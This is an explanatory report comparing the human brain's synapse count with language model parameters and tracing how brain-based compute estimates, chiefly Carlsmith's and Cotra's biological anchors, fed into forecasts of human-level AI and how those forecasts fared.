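# Synapse Counts, Retrieval-Augmented Language Models and the Compute Needed for Human-Level AI

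## The basic terms and numbers for brains and language models

The human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections through which its nerve cells signal to one another. Many large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have between 100 billion and 1 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The brain's count is 100 to 1,000 times larger, but that gap doesn't necessarily measure how far AI has to go. People have used brain figures to guess at the future of AI for decades. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, describes the classic version, in which Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil forecast when computer hardware would equal the brain.

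A language model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses could reach human level if a synapse did about as much work as a parameter, if size were what limited the models, and if people agreed on what counts as human-level. The synapse count also needs to be roughly right, and it is less certain than the round number suggests.

### Synapses and parameters

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, it fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, which travels down a long projection towards other cells. At the junction with the next neuron, called a synapse, the spike releases chemicals that cross a narrow gap and push that neuron's voltage up or down. Neuroscientists often summarise a synapse's effect in one number, the synaptic weight, which is the expected size of the push. If a neuron fires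 once its voltage has risen by 15 millivolts, and each incoming spike adds half a millivolt (made-up values), thirty spikes arriving close together will make it fire. Synaptic weights change with the recent activity of both cells, which is part of how a brain learns.

A parameter is a number inside an artificial neural network that training changes. For example, a unit with two inputs might compute 0.5 × (first input) + 2 × (second input) + 1. Its three parameters are 0.5, 2 and 1. The 0.5 and the 2 closely resemble synaptic weights because each sets how strongly one signal counts, and this likeness makes it attractive to compare parameters with synapses.

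This report writes large numbers in shorthand, where 1e14 means a 1 followed by 14 zeros, or 100 trillion. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1e11 parameters and 1e14 synapses are three orders of magnitude apart.

### Training, running and the compute each takes

A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. "Unhelpful" might become three tokens, "un", "help" and "ful". Training starts with random parameter values. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the token that did come next more probable. It repeats this process over billions or trillions of tokens.

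Model size, the amount of text and the amount of computation are separate quantities, and a developer can trade them against each other. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, gives the deliberately silly example of a model with 1e11 parameters that is randomly initialized and trained on a single token. The model would be as large as many famous ones but would have no useful knowledge.

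A FLOP, short for floating point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. The small unit above needs two multiplications and two additions, so running it once takes 4 FLOP. Computing speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), so a computer that runs the unit 1,000 times a second is working at 4,000 FLOP/s. Byrnes puts the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, at about 8.3e13 FLOP/s.

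A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. A model with 1e11 parameters trained on 1e12 tokens of text therefore needs about 6e23 FLOP, and so does a model with 1e10 parameters trained on 1e13 tokens. This is one reason a model's parameter count alone is a poor measure of the resources used to train it.

Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model, a one-off amount. Running compute is the FLOP/s needed to use the trained model at a given speed. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition network. It uses about 1e10 FLOP to classify one image, but training it took about 1e19, a billion times more. An idealised chip sustaining 1e14 FLOP/s would train the network in about 28 hours and could then classify 10,000 images per second.

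Brains have a version of this distinction too, with a very different ratio. Byrnes points out that bringing up a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the compute of one year of that engineer's work. He contrasts this with a claim by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, that the same factor might be "several hundred million" for AI. Byrnes says he has no great explanation for the mismatch. Because of it, anyone who quotes a brain-based compute figure has to specify whether it is for training or running, and a synapse count relates mostly to running.

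FLOP/s measure only how fast a computer does arithmetic. The computer also has to store numbers and move them to where the arithmetic happens, and as Carlsmith understands it, arithmetic is often not the bottleneck. He cites a large brain simulation run by Eugene Izhikevich. Storing its synaptic weights would have taken 10,000 terabytes of memory, which Izhikevich did not have, so the program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

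In retrieval, a language model searches an external collection of text, called a datastore, and uses what it finds to predict text or answer questions. The text in the datastore does not count towards the model's parameters.

### Where the synapse count comes from

Nobody has counted the synapses of a whole human brain. Published totals come either from scaling up counts in small tissue samples or from multiplying the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron. Most of the problems with these totals come from the multiplication.

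The number of neurons in the human brain is usually put at 86 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traces this figure to a 2009 study of four male brains and calculates that those data support an average between 73 and 99 billion (a 95% confidence interval). The only other whole-brain count he could find, which used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women, supports an average between 61 and 73 billion. He considers possible reasons for the difference, including age, brain weight and errors in the procedure, and finds none of them convincing. This uncertainty is minor for forecasters, because the neuron count may be off by a third, while estimates of the synapse count differ by a factor of ten.

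About 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, or 19%, are in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*. Most of the others are granule cells in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain. Granule cells have only a handful of synapses each, according to AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain*, while a Purkinje cell, also in the cerebellum, can have 200,000. An average number of synapses per neuron therefore combines very different cells, and multiplying a typical cortical figure by all 86 billion neurons gives far too high a total.

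(The elephant is a good warning against bare counts. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human number. 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum.)

Tissue samples avoid the problem, at least for the cortex. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) sampled the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the human cortex, from the brains of five young men after death. It counted synapses under an electron microscope to get a density for each region, then multiplied that density by the region's volume. The average total was 164 trillion synapses, with a standard deviation of 17% between brains. To check whether synapses decay before the tissue is preserved, the study also tested the effect of a delay on the brains of a dog,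 a cow and three pigs. Waiting two days lowered the density by 3.9%, too little to distinguish from chance.

AI Impacts starts from a similar figure, 1.4e14 synapses for the neocortex, and extends it to the whole brain in two ways. The neocortex fills about 80% of the brain's volume, so if synapse count is proportional to volume, the whole brain has about 1.3 times as many synapses as the neocortex. The neocortex uses about 44% of the brain's energy, so if synapse count is proportional to energy use instead, the factor is about 2.3. The resulting range for the whole brain is 1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses. Both assumptions are only reasonable guesses, because AI Impacts found no convincing measurements of synapse density outside the cortex.

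A more recent sample gives limited support to the older estimate of 1.5e14 synapses in the cortex. In *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, Shapson-Coe, Berger and colleagues (2024) mapped a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex that surgeons had removed to reach the source of a patient's epilepsy. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* reports that the piece contains about 57,000 cells, of which some 16,000 are neurons, and 150 million synapses. A cubic millimetre is about a millionth of a brain, so scaling up also gives 1.5e14. But this calculation treats the whole brain as if it were temporal cortex, and it relies on one tiny sample from one patient. BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex*, an entry in a Harvard database, quotes an older value of a trillion synapses per cubic centimetre,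 nearly seven times the density of the 2024 sample. The older value is probably the less reliable one. The same entry puts the cortical total at 1.5e14, which at that density would fit into 150 cubic centimetres, whereas AI Impacts cites a neocortical volume of about 1,000.

Many texts say the brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses. Carlsmith uses this range and quotes a standard neuroscience textbook that derives it from an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. Some papers give only the top of the range. For example, *Revealing the Synaptic Hodology of Mammalian Neural Circuits With Multiscale Neurocartography* gives 1,000 trillion connections.

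Byrnes thinks 1e14 is a much better guess than 1e15, for two reasons. First, Carlsmith's upper figure seems to come partly from a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who used 1e15 without explaining it. Second, the calculation behind that figure rounds several numbers up at once and doesn't account for the fact that most neurons are not cortical pyramidal cells, the large branching cells that do have thousands of synapses each. The same objection applies to the textbook's reasoning. AI Impacts found a very similar error in Wikipedia, which had multiplied 7,000 synapses per neuron by 100 billion neurons to get 7e14. The paper it relied on gave 7,000 only for the 20 billion neurons of the neocortex, which makes 1.4e14. A higher cortical estimate of 3.6e14, in BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cortex*, depends on 29,800 synapses per neuron, a figure that the database's curators could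 not find in the source cited for it.

Byrnes looks right about this. Estimates based on examining tissue cluster between 1e14 and about 3e14, while the case for 1e15 rests mostly on a calculation from an average that does not apply. In the opening comparison with a trillion-parameter model, the brain has 100 times as many synapses as the model has parameters if the count is 1e14, and 1,000 times as many if it is 1e15.

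### What "human-level" means

The definition of "human-level AI" is less settled than the synapse count. Authors use the term for quite different things, and a compute estimate for one of them can be badly wrong for another.

At the lower end, human-level means passing a particular test. Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, has asked how much compute a human-parity AI will need five years after one is first demonstrated. When Byrnes wrote, the median answer from 108 forecasters was 3e17 FLOP/s. Byrnes uses a much more demanding definition, the ability to invent new science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could. Yet he estimates that this would take 1e14 FLOP/s or less, which is more than three orders of magnitude below the Metaculus median.

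Byrnes thinks the harder goal needs less computing power, partly because the two goals may call for different machines. A huge language model, built by scaling up familiar methods, might pass the Metaculus test. Byrnes is confident that a von Neumann-level AI needs important new ideas, and he expects a system built on those ideas to need no more computing power than a brain after a few years of refinement. Even if that expectation is wrong, much of the disagreement may be about the goal.

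Carlsmith's definition is broader than either. He asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for any cognitive task that the human brain can perform, and he judges performance only by inputs and outputs, so consciousness, for instance, is not part of the question. His examples have time limits: solving a complex software problem from a written description within an hour, reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week as well as an average reviewer would, and earning a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam mathematics competition within six hours. The standard is a generic human brain. It requires enough computing power for whichever task somebody picks, so a machine that earned a perfect Putnam score but could not review the paper would fall short. It does not require one system to match the best physicist and the best novelist at the same time.

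## How the biological anchor turns the brain into a compute forecast

A biological anchor is an estimate of the compute AI will need that starts from a quantity in biology. The best-known are in Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra starts from the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s by Carlsmith, who was her colleague at Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, by which she means a single trained model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because this definition is about effects on the world, it doesn't quite match any of the definitions of human-level above, though she thinks such a model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person.

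She first estimates how much compute it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods, and then estimates when somebody could afford that much. Only the first estimate relies on the brain, and most of her forecast's error turned out to be in the second.

### From synapses to FLOP/s

Carlsmith's main approach, which he calls the mechanistic method, is to estimate how much arithmetic a computer would need to imitate the signals that brain cells send one another. He leaves out nearly everything else that happens inside a cell because he reasons that it can affect what a person does only by changing the cell's signals.

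Carlsmith (2020) summarizes the multiplication in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. He starts from the textbook range of 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, thinks each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, and allows 1 to 100 FLOP each time a spike reaches a synapse. Multiplying the low ends gives 1e13 FLOP/s, and multiplying the high ends gives 1e17 FLOP/s.

One FLOP per spike is enough for the simplest model of a synapse, which in the earlier half-millivolt example adds one spike's push to the neuron's running total. The allowance of up to 100 covers the possibility that real synapses do something more complicated. Spread over about 1e11 neurons, the overall estimate comes to between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The top of that range is enough to run a more detailed electrical model of the cell than Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to think necessary.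 His best guess is that the same estimate also covers learning and that slower kinds of signalling add little to it.

The range from 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s covers four orders of magnitude. The synapse count contributes one, the firing rate another, and the FLOP per spike two. So even a perfect synapse count would leave a thousandfold uncertainty in the brain's FLOP/s.

As a check, Carlsmith also scales up from the retina, the layer of neural tissue at the back of the eye, whose function computers can partly imitate. Moravec estimated that the retina performs 1e9 calculations per second, which implies 1e12 to 1e15 for the whole brain. But recent neural networks that predict how retinal cells fire seem to need 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, which implies 1e16 to 1e20 for the brain. Carlsmith gives these numbers less weight, partly because the networks may do far more arithmetic than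 the cells' function requires.

He thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is required. He is estimating how much compute would suffice, which may be more than the minimum. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge to check whether you have enough to build a new one. You might learn that 100,000 bricks will do, but not whether a better design could use half as many.

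### From FLOP/s to parameters and data

Cotra takes 1e15 FLOP/s as her central estimate for the brain and raises it tenfold, to 1e16, based on her impression of how sophisticated network designs were in 2020. The factor of ten is a judgement call, based partly on a brief comparison by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who advised on the report, in which human technologies tended to use roughly 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts.

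The unit is FLOP per subjective second, where a subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second. The research institute Epoch AI repeats Cotra's example in its guide to the forecasting model. People read three or four words per second, so a language model that runs on 1,000 times the brain's FLOP/s but reads 3,000 to 4,000 words per second does about as much computation per subjective second as a person.

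Next she estimates the parameter count from networks that existed in 2020, which typically perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. She expects a transformative model to process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second, based on how fast people talk and react and how often synapses fire. A model running on 1e16 FLOP/s would then have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. She expects developers to keep the count down where they can, because models with fewer parameters need less data, so she divides the FLOP/s by about 30 and gets 3e14 parameters.

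That number is close to the brain's synapse count, as Cotra notes. She calculated it by multiplying the brain's FLOP/s by ten and dividing by thirty, not by assigning one parameter to each synapse. Her parameter count is therefore a third of the brain's FLOP/s, whatever the number of synapses. It is close to the synapse count because Carlsmith's central estimate works out to 1 to 10 FLOP/s per synapse. If the estimate were 1,000 FLOP/s per synapse, the same calculation would give the model over 300 times as many parameters as the brain has synapses.

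The parameter count determines the amount of training data through a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its size, data and compute. With her central values, a model with P parameters needs about 1,700 × P^0.8 data points, so a model ten times larger needs about six times as much data.

How much experience makes up one data point depends on how soon feedback arrives. A language model's next-word prediction can be scored immediately, so a single token can be a data point. Somebody learning to run a research project may wait months for equivalent feedback. Cotra uses the term "effective horizon length" for the amount of experience it takes, on average, to tell whether a change made the system better or worse.

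### Working the sum

The training compute is then a product:

training FLOP = (FLOP per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per horizon) × (number of horizons)

Cotra tries this on a small case, a model that could pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. Learning a game takes a person hours, so she sets the horizon at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. A mouse has about 1e12 synapses, which she converts to about 1e12 FLOP/s. She guesses that the model has to be bigger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, and settles on 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and 3e9 parameters. The scaling law then asks for 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8, or about 6.5e10 data points. Each one is an hour of play, so that makes about seven million years of gaming. The product is 3,600 × 1e11 × 6.5e10, or about 2e25 FLOP, which she prices at $200 million. (Anyone checking her arithmetic should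 know that the printed formula has 1e11 where the parameter count belongs. That would give 4e26. Her stated answer fits 3e9.)

The same calculation applies to a brain-sized model. With 3e14 parameters, the model needs about 6.5e14 data points under the scaling law. If each data point takes 32 seconds at 1e16 FLOP per second, training needs about 2e32 FLOP. Cotra's published median for short horizons is lower, about 1e31, presumably because she combined probability distributions, while this calculation uses one middle value for each quantity.

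She splits the horizons into three ranges. Short horizons run from one second to about 17 minutes, medium ones from there to about 12 days, and long ones from there to 32 years. The median compute estimates are 1e31, 3e34 and 1e38 FLOP, respectively. They differ only because of the horizon, which she names as her biggest source of uncertainty.

Her case for a long horizon starts with the observation that standard training methods learn far less efficiently than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, was trained on 300 billion tokens, which a person would need about 3,000 years to read. A transformative model would need to learn more efficiently than that. Evolution shaped the human ability to learn over generations that lasted months or years, so training might have to test for the same ability on a similar timescale. But human trainers can reward a good intermediate step without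 waiting for the final result, and skills that a model learns on short tasks may carry over to long ones.

Nobody knew how to weigh these considerations. In one of Cotra's simple models, a fraction of the training data goes to the skills with the shortest horizons, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is 4.4 years if the fraction is 0.2 and 15 minutes if it is 0.8.

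The synapse count affects training compute much less than the horizon length does. It enters the calculation through FLOP/s and again through the number of parameters, which determines the amount of data. Ten times as many synapses means ten times the FLOP/s and about six times the data, so the disagreement between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses changes the training compute by a factor of about 63. Moving from the short-horizon median to the long-horizon median multiplies the compute by ten million.

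### The anchors that skip the parameter count

Cotra calls the three calculations above neural network anchors. She has three other anchors, and weights each of the six by how likely she thinks it is to be about right. The table gives her numbers, plus a last column calculated from her formulas.

| Anchor | Taken from biology | Median training FLOP | Weight | Effect of ten times as many human synapses |
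|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain FLOP/s over 32 years | 1e28 | 5% | × 10 |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain FLOP/s | 1e31 | 20% | × 63 |
| Genome | Brain FLOP/s and the size of the genome | 3e33 | 10% | × 10 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain FLOP/s | 3e34 | 30% | × 63 |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain FLOP/s | 1e38 | 15% | × 63 |
| Evolution | Computation in all ancestral nervous systems | 1e41 | 10% | none |

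The remaining 10% is for the possibility that the requirement is higher than any of these.

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplies 1e15 FLOP/s by a billion seconds, about 32 years, and gets 1e24 FLOP. She then adds three orders of magnitude, largely because AI systems need much more experience than children do. AlphaStar, for example, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, trained on the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes. She adds roughly one more because the low end of the resulting range was already affordable in 2020, and she thought some company would have built human-level AI by then if it cost that little.

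The genome anchor keeps the brain's FLOP/s but replaces the parameter count with the information in human DNA, about 7.5e8 bytes, because evolution only had to find a genome, which then builds the brain. Cotra doubts that researchers could quickly design anything so compact, since it would have to perform millions of operations per parameter, while ordinary networks perform 1 to 100. She also notes that if the number of data points depended on the size of a mouse's genome, which is about the same as ours, training the earlier video game learner would have cost $2 million to $3 million. People had tried and failed to build systems that learn this way, which she counts as substantial evidence against the anchor.

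The evolution anchor is based on the nervous systems of our ancestors rather than the human brain. Cotra assumes that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system she estimates at 10,000 FLOP/s, and that 1e21 ancestors were alive at any time. Over about 1e16 seconds, this comes to 1e41 FLOP.

### How the forecast fared

The second half of Cotra's forecast estimates how fast developers' access to compute will grow. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, that a developer's spending on one training run would double every two years after 2025, and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. Her median date for an affordable transformative model was 2052, which she rounded to 2050, with about an 8% chance before 2030.

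Scott Alexander returned to Cotra's report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). A date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible to him, and he put the current range of opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s. He thinks Cotra got most of the hard parts right, including the enormous build-out of data centres. But he says she underestimated the growth of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. She expected it to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, and it grew by a factor of 10.7.

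In a 2025 review, John Crox examined a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which builds on Cotra's and adds the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. Crox used Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025, which showed physical compute growing 3.6-fold and algorithms becoming 3.0 times as efficient each year. Cotra had expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year. When Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's model, its date for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI) moved from 2043 to 2030.

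Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had spent the least time on. Her main source, a 2020 study of image-recognition networks by Hernandez and Brown, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she suspected that researchers make faster progress on narrow benchmarks than they would on a transformative task. Alexander says later research found that the study's rate was already too slow, because AlexNet's level was an easy target with little room left for improvement and progress at the frontier was faster. Even without Cotra's adjustment, a 16-month halving time is a gain of only 1.7 times a year, well short of 3.0.

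The figure of 3.6 for Cotra's expectation may be a mistake, because the article gives the same figure for the actual growth of physical compute, though the match could be a coincidence. Multiplying the assumptions that Epoch AI lists for the years after 2025 gives growth of 2.4 to 2.6 times a year. If that range better reflects what Cotra expected, her error about growth was larger than Alexander says.

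A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. GPT-3 took about 1e23 FLOP to train in 2020, and the medium-horizon median is 3e34. At 2.5 times a year, effective compute covers that distance in 29 years, arriving in 2049. At 3.6 times a year it takes 21 years, and at 10.7 times a year it takes 11, which means 2031. (Cotra's real model is more complicated, with growth that slows down as it approaches limits.)

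Alexander also argues that the choice of anchor hardly mattered, because the extreme anchors cancel out and the medium-horizon anchor alone would have given nearly the same forecast. He adds that the differences between horizons are small compared with the twelve orders of magnitude that AI had to cross.

But the short and long medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, which is substantial even compared with twelve. That gap amounts to about 18 years at Cotra's slower growth rate and about 7 years at growth of 10.7 times a year. The choice of anchor looks unimportant in hindsight largely because growth was so fast.

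His evidence against the short-horizon anchor has a different problem, which is that it concerns the length of a task, while Cotra's horizon is how quickly feedback arrives in training, which can be much shorter. METR, a research group, measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long those tasks take a skilled person. When Alexander wrote, systems had long since mastered tasks of a few seconds and were approaching tasks of a full day, so he considers the "seconds" anchor ruled out. In Cotra's example, a customer service call lasts minutes, but she expects the horizon to be substantially shorter, partly because learning to produce sensible English is probably a significant part of the training and has a horizon closer to a single token.

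### Whether the method was sound

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, had rejected the approach years earlier. As Alexander tells it, Yudkowsky didn't trust the anchors and expected some new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. For example, nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but plenty of people could in 1920, and steady gains in efficiency don't describe that change well. He also thought that if existing methods weren't going to succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then, so he expected AI sooner than Cotra did.

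Alexander gives him credit for the conclusion but thinks the new paradigm never came and existing methods succeeded early instead. A critic replied in 2026 that the paradigm, or something close to it, did come when developers began letting trained models compute for longer before answering. Alexander had considered this change and judged it too small to count. Others pointed out that the extra computation quickly gets expensive, so it can't replace larger training runs for long. The dispute seems hard to settle without an agreed definition of a paradigm.

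The critic's main complaint applies at any growth rate. Multiplying rough guesses works well when each guess is nearly right. Five guesses that are each off by a factor of two typically give an answer off by a factor of about five, because some of the errors cancel. But if one guess is unrelated to the thing being estimated, so is the answer, and averaging it with other answers doesn't help. The critic's example is the amount of computation nematodes have done since the first nervous systems, which has no bearing on what it takes to build a mind. If a procedure includes such a number, people should be suspicious of its other numbers too.

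This argument goes too far against the neural network anchors, which don't depend on the worms, but it is a good reason not to treat the corrected forecast as a success for the brain figure. If effective compute starts at 1e23 FLOP in 2020 and grows by a factor of 10.7 each year, it passes the lifetime anchor in about 2025 and the evolution anchor in about 2037. Almost any requirement between the two would have produced a date that seemed reasonable in 2026. The date depended mostly on the growth rate, so we can't tell from the record so far whether 1e15 FLOP/s was a good starting point.

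The blogger Nostalgebraist made a related criticism that has held up well. He thought the elaborate model really depended on one or two parameters, chiefly the assumption that hardware would keep getting cheaper. He also remarked in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image classifiers, which turned out to matter more than his main argument.

Karnofsky defends the method more modestly in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard but still finds the anchors useful for limiting the range of plausible dates. Carlsmith's estimate can support that use, because a compute budget that is probably enough is a reason to doubt very late dates. But it gives little reason to doubt early ones, and the forecast missed in the early direction.

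### What forecasters use now

In 2022 Cotra moved her own date earlier, to about 2040, according to Alexander, who guesses that it is even earlier now. Much of her framework is still in use, including effective compute and the comparison between what training requires and what developers can afford, but the brain is now an optional part of it. Davidson's model takes the training requirement as an input, which a forecaster can base on Cotra's anchors or on anything else.

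Epoch AI's Direct Approach bases its compute requirement on scaling laws for text, not synapse counts. It estimates how much training a model would need before its writing became hard to tell from a person's over long passages. The AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, looks at the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Alexander reports their guess that AI will start to seriously speed up its own development once systems can handle tasks that last between a few weeks and a few months.

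## Whether human-level performance requires copying the brain

Cotra's anchors use the brain's computing power as a central estimate. A transformative model will need roughly as much compute as the brain, perhaps ten times more, though the true figure could be higher or lower. This estimate is easy to confuse with two stronger claims: that the brain's compute is enough for human-level AI (an upper bound on the requirement), and that human-level AI needs at least that much (a lower bound).

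The existence of brains supports only an upper bound on the compute needed for human-level AI. Brains already do what people want such AI to do, and they use a finite amount of computation, so that amount is enough for at least one method. This single example can't show whether another method would need less, or how inefficient the brain is. Anyone who uses the brain's computation as a middle estimate has to assume something about the brain's efficiency.

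Even the upper bound holds only for someone who knows the right algorithm. Carlsmith includes this condition in his estimate and warns that the software may be very hard to create. Jacob Cannell, who writes about brain-inspired AI, thinks hardware is no longer the obstacle. In *Brain Efficiency*, he says that about 1,000 GPUs (graphics chips, which do most AI computation) could already run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network if researchers knew what they still don't know about how the brain works.

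If the old bridge in Carlsmith's comparison were steel, asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to it would make little sense until you said what you wanted to know. With the brain, you might want to know the least compute that could do the same tasks, the compute needed by a system that has to work in a brain-like way, or the compute needed by a system that real engineers and training methods could find. Forecasters mostly need the last figure. The brain's compute is not an upper limit on that figure, because the first design anyone finds may need far more compute than a brain does.

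### Why less than a brain might be enough

The brain's compute is a lower bound on the compute needed for human-level AI only if three conditions hold, and there are good reasons to doubt all of them. The brain would have to use nearly all of its compute for abilities that AI needs, and do that work with about as little compute as any system could. A computer would also have to reproduce the brain's own steps to get the same results.

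Some of the brain's work is irrelevant to most uses of AI. Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, gives the example of smell, though he guesses that cutting such functions would save only about a factor of two. He expects larger savings because humans have evolved very little since science began, so the brain's design is presumably not the best one for doing science. He also thinks the whole cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, is a workaround for how slowly neurons pass signals along, a problem computer chips don't have.

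Paul Christiano's example is chess, which people used to regard as a test of the whole intellect. He said in 2018 that playing it much better than a human takes "a brain very much smaller than an insect brain". In a rough check, Byrnes estimated that a network like the one in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, probably has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has perhaps a million neurons and a billion synapses.

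The difference between the chess program and the bee is smaller when measured in FLOP. A network of this kind applies the same parameters to each of the 64 squares, so evaluating one position takes around 6e9 FLOP, and the program evaluates many positions before each move. At Carlsmith's rates, a bee's billion synapses correspond to between 1e8 and 1e11 FLOP/s. The chess program has far fewer parameters than the bee has synapses, but it doesn't obviously do less arithmetic. Training also takes a lot of compute. AlphaGo Zero, a related program for Go, played about 5 million games against itself.

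Christiano thinks science makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but he thinks nobody knows how much better. He finds it conceivable that something only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would outcompete people in those fields.

Byrnes compares copying the brain's steps to multiplying two numbers on a laptop by simulating the chip of a pocket calculator. The laptop can multiply the numbers directly in a few clock cycles. Simulating the chip is orders of magnitude slower, because the laptop has to track thousands of transistors, wires and capacitors as they interact. Byrnes thinks that simulating neurons running a learning algorithm is wasteful in the same way. He estimates that an engineer who understood the algorithm and programmed it directly would need perhaps 100 times less compute, but he admits that he gives no justification for the number.

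In December 2025 he added a real example, the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console whose processor ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer set out to imitate the console perfectly and struggled to get the result to run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster. Imperfect imitations had run the same games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, so exactness raised the required clock speed by a factor of about 100. But even the imperfect imitations used a processor with about eight times the clock speed of the original, which suggests that moving a design to unfamiliar hardware can require extra computing power even when the imitation doesn't have to be exact.

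Carlsmith describes two similar cases in biology. The first is a neuron that helps locusts jump away from approaching objects. Researchers think the electrical events in its branches and body add, multiply and take logarithms, which a program could do directly. The second is a group of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and their relatives, which produces the rhythms that move the stomach muscles. One study simulated more than 20 million versions of part of this circuit and found that very different settings gave much the same rhythm. Carlsmith suspects you could produce the rhythm without modelling neurons at all. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told him that the biological details also help it change smoothly between modes of operation, which most models can't do. A program that reproduces the rhythm may therefore still leave out details that matter for other things the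 circuit does.

These cases are among Carlsmith's reasons for thinking that his range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s could be too high. He also guesses that in many parts of the brain only a neuron's average firing rate matters, not the timing of each spike, and models based on rates might need fewer FLOP. The arithmetic could also be less precise, since a standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers and he thinks 8 bits would be enough for a synapse. He also considers reasons the range could be too low. He finds them weaker, though he points out that showing an amount of compute is enough is generally easier than showing it is required.

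No one knows how much less compute than the brain uses might be enough. Yudkowsky has said that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind on a 286, a chip from 1982. Byrnes found no written argument for this, but he did find an argument against it. Handling live video takes at least a few operations for every pixel of every frame, which is already more than a 286 can manage. This argument sets a lower bound on compute based on the task rather than the brain.

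### Birds and planes

People often argue that human-level AI requires something brain-like because the brain is so complicated. Brains have many features that AI systems lack and nobody fully understands, and evolution took a very long time to produce them. On this view, human-level AI must be far away.

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo replies that the brain would look like this whether or not AI was easy. Even if a simple network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long, were enough for human-level performance, natural selection would still have selected against it. A brain ten times bigger would need ten times the energy and might not fit through the birth canal, and a childhood ten times longer would give predators more chances. Searching for clever wiring adds almost no burden, since evolution already tests millions of individuals over millions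 of generations. Kokotajlo adds that a simple, highly capable brain might not care about reproducing, so many of our instincts may exist to keep us pursuing that goal and have little to do with intelligence.

If the brain would be complicated whether or not human-level performance requires copying it, its complexity is almost no evidence either way. In the 1890s, someone could have listed many mysteries about birds, such as how they soar without flapping and how they steer. People built planes while several of those mysteries were still unsolved, and the planes flew without feathers or flapping.

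Kokotajlo allows that a better version of the argument could work. Someone would have to identify a particular feature of the brain, show that transformative AI needs it, and show that researchers won't find it soon after they have enough compute. His example is people's ability to learn from little data. An AI that runs a company or designs chips can't make a million expensive mistakes while learning, so it might well have to learn as quickly as a person does. If neither decades of research nor larger networks produced that ability, there would be a real case for long delays. He calls this a good argument but doesn't accept it yet, partly because he suspects somebody in 1895 could have made an equally plausible one about energy efficiency or flight control.

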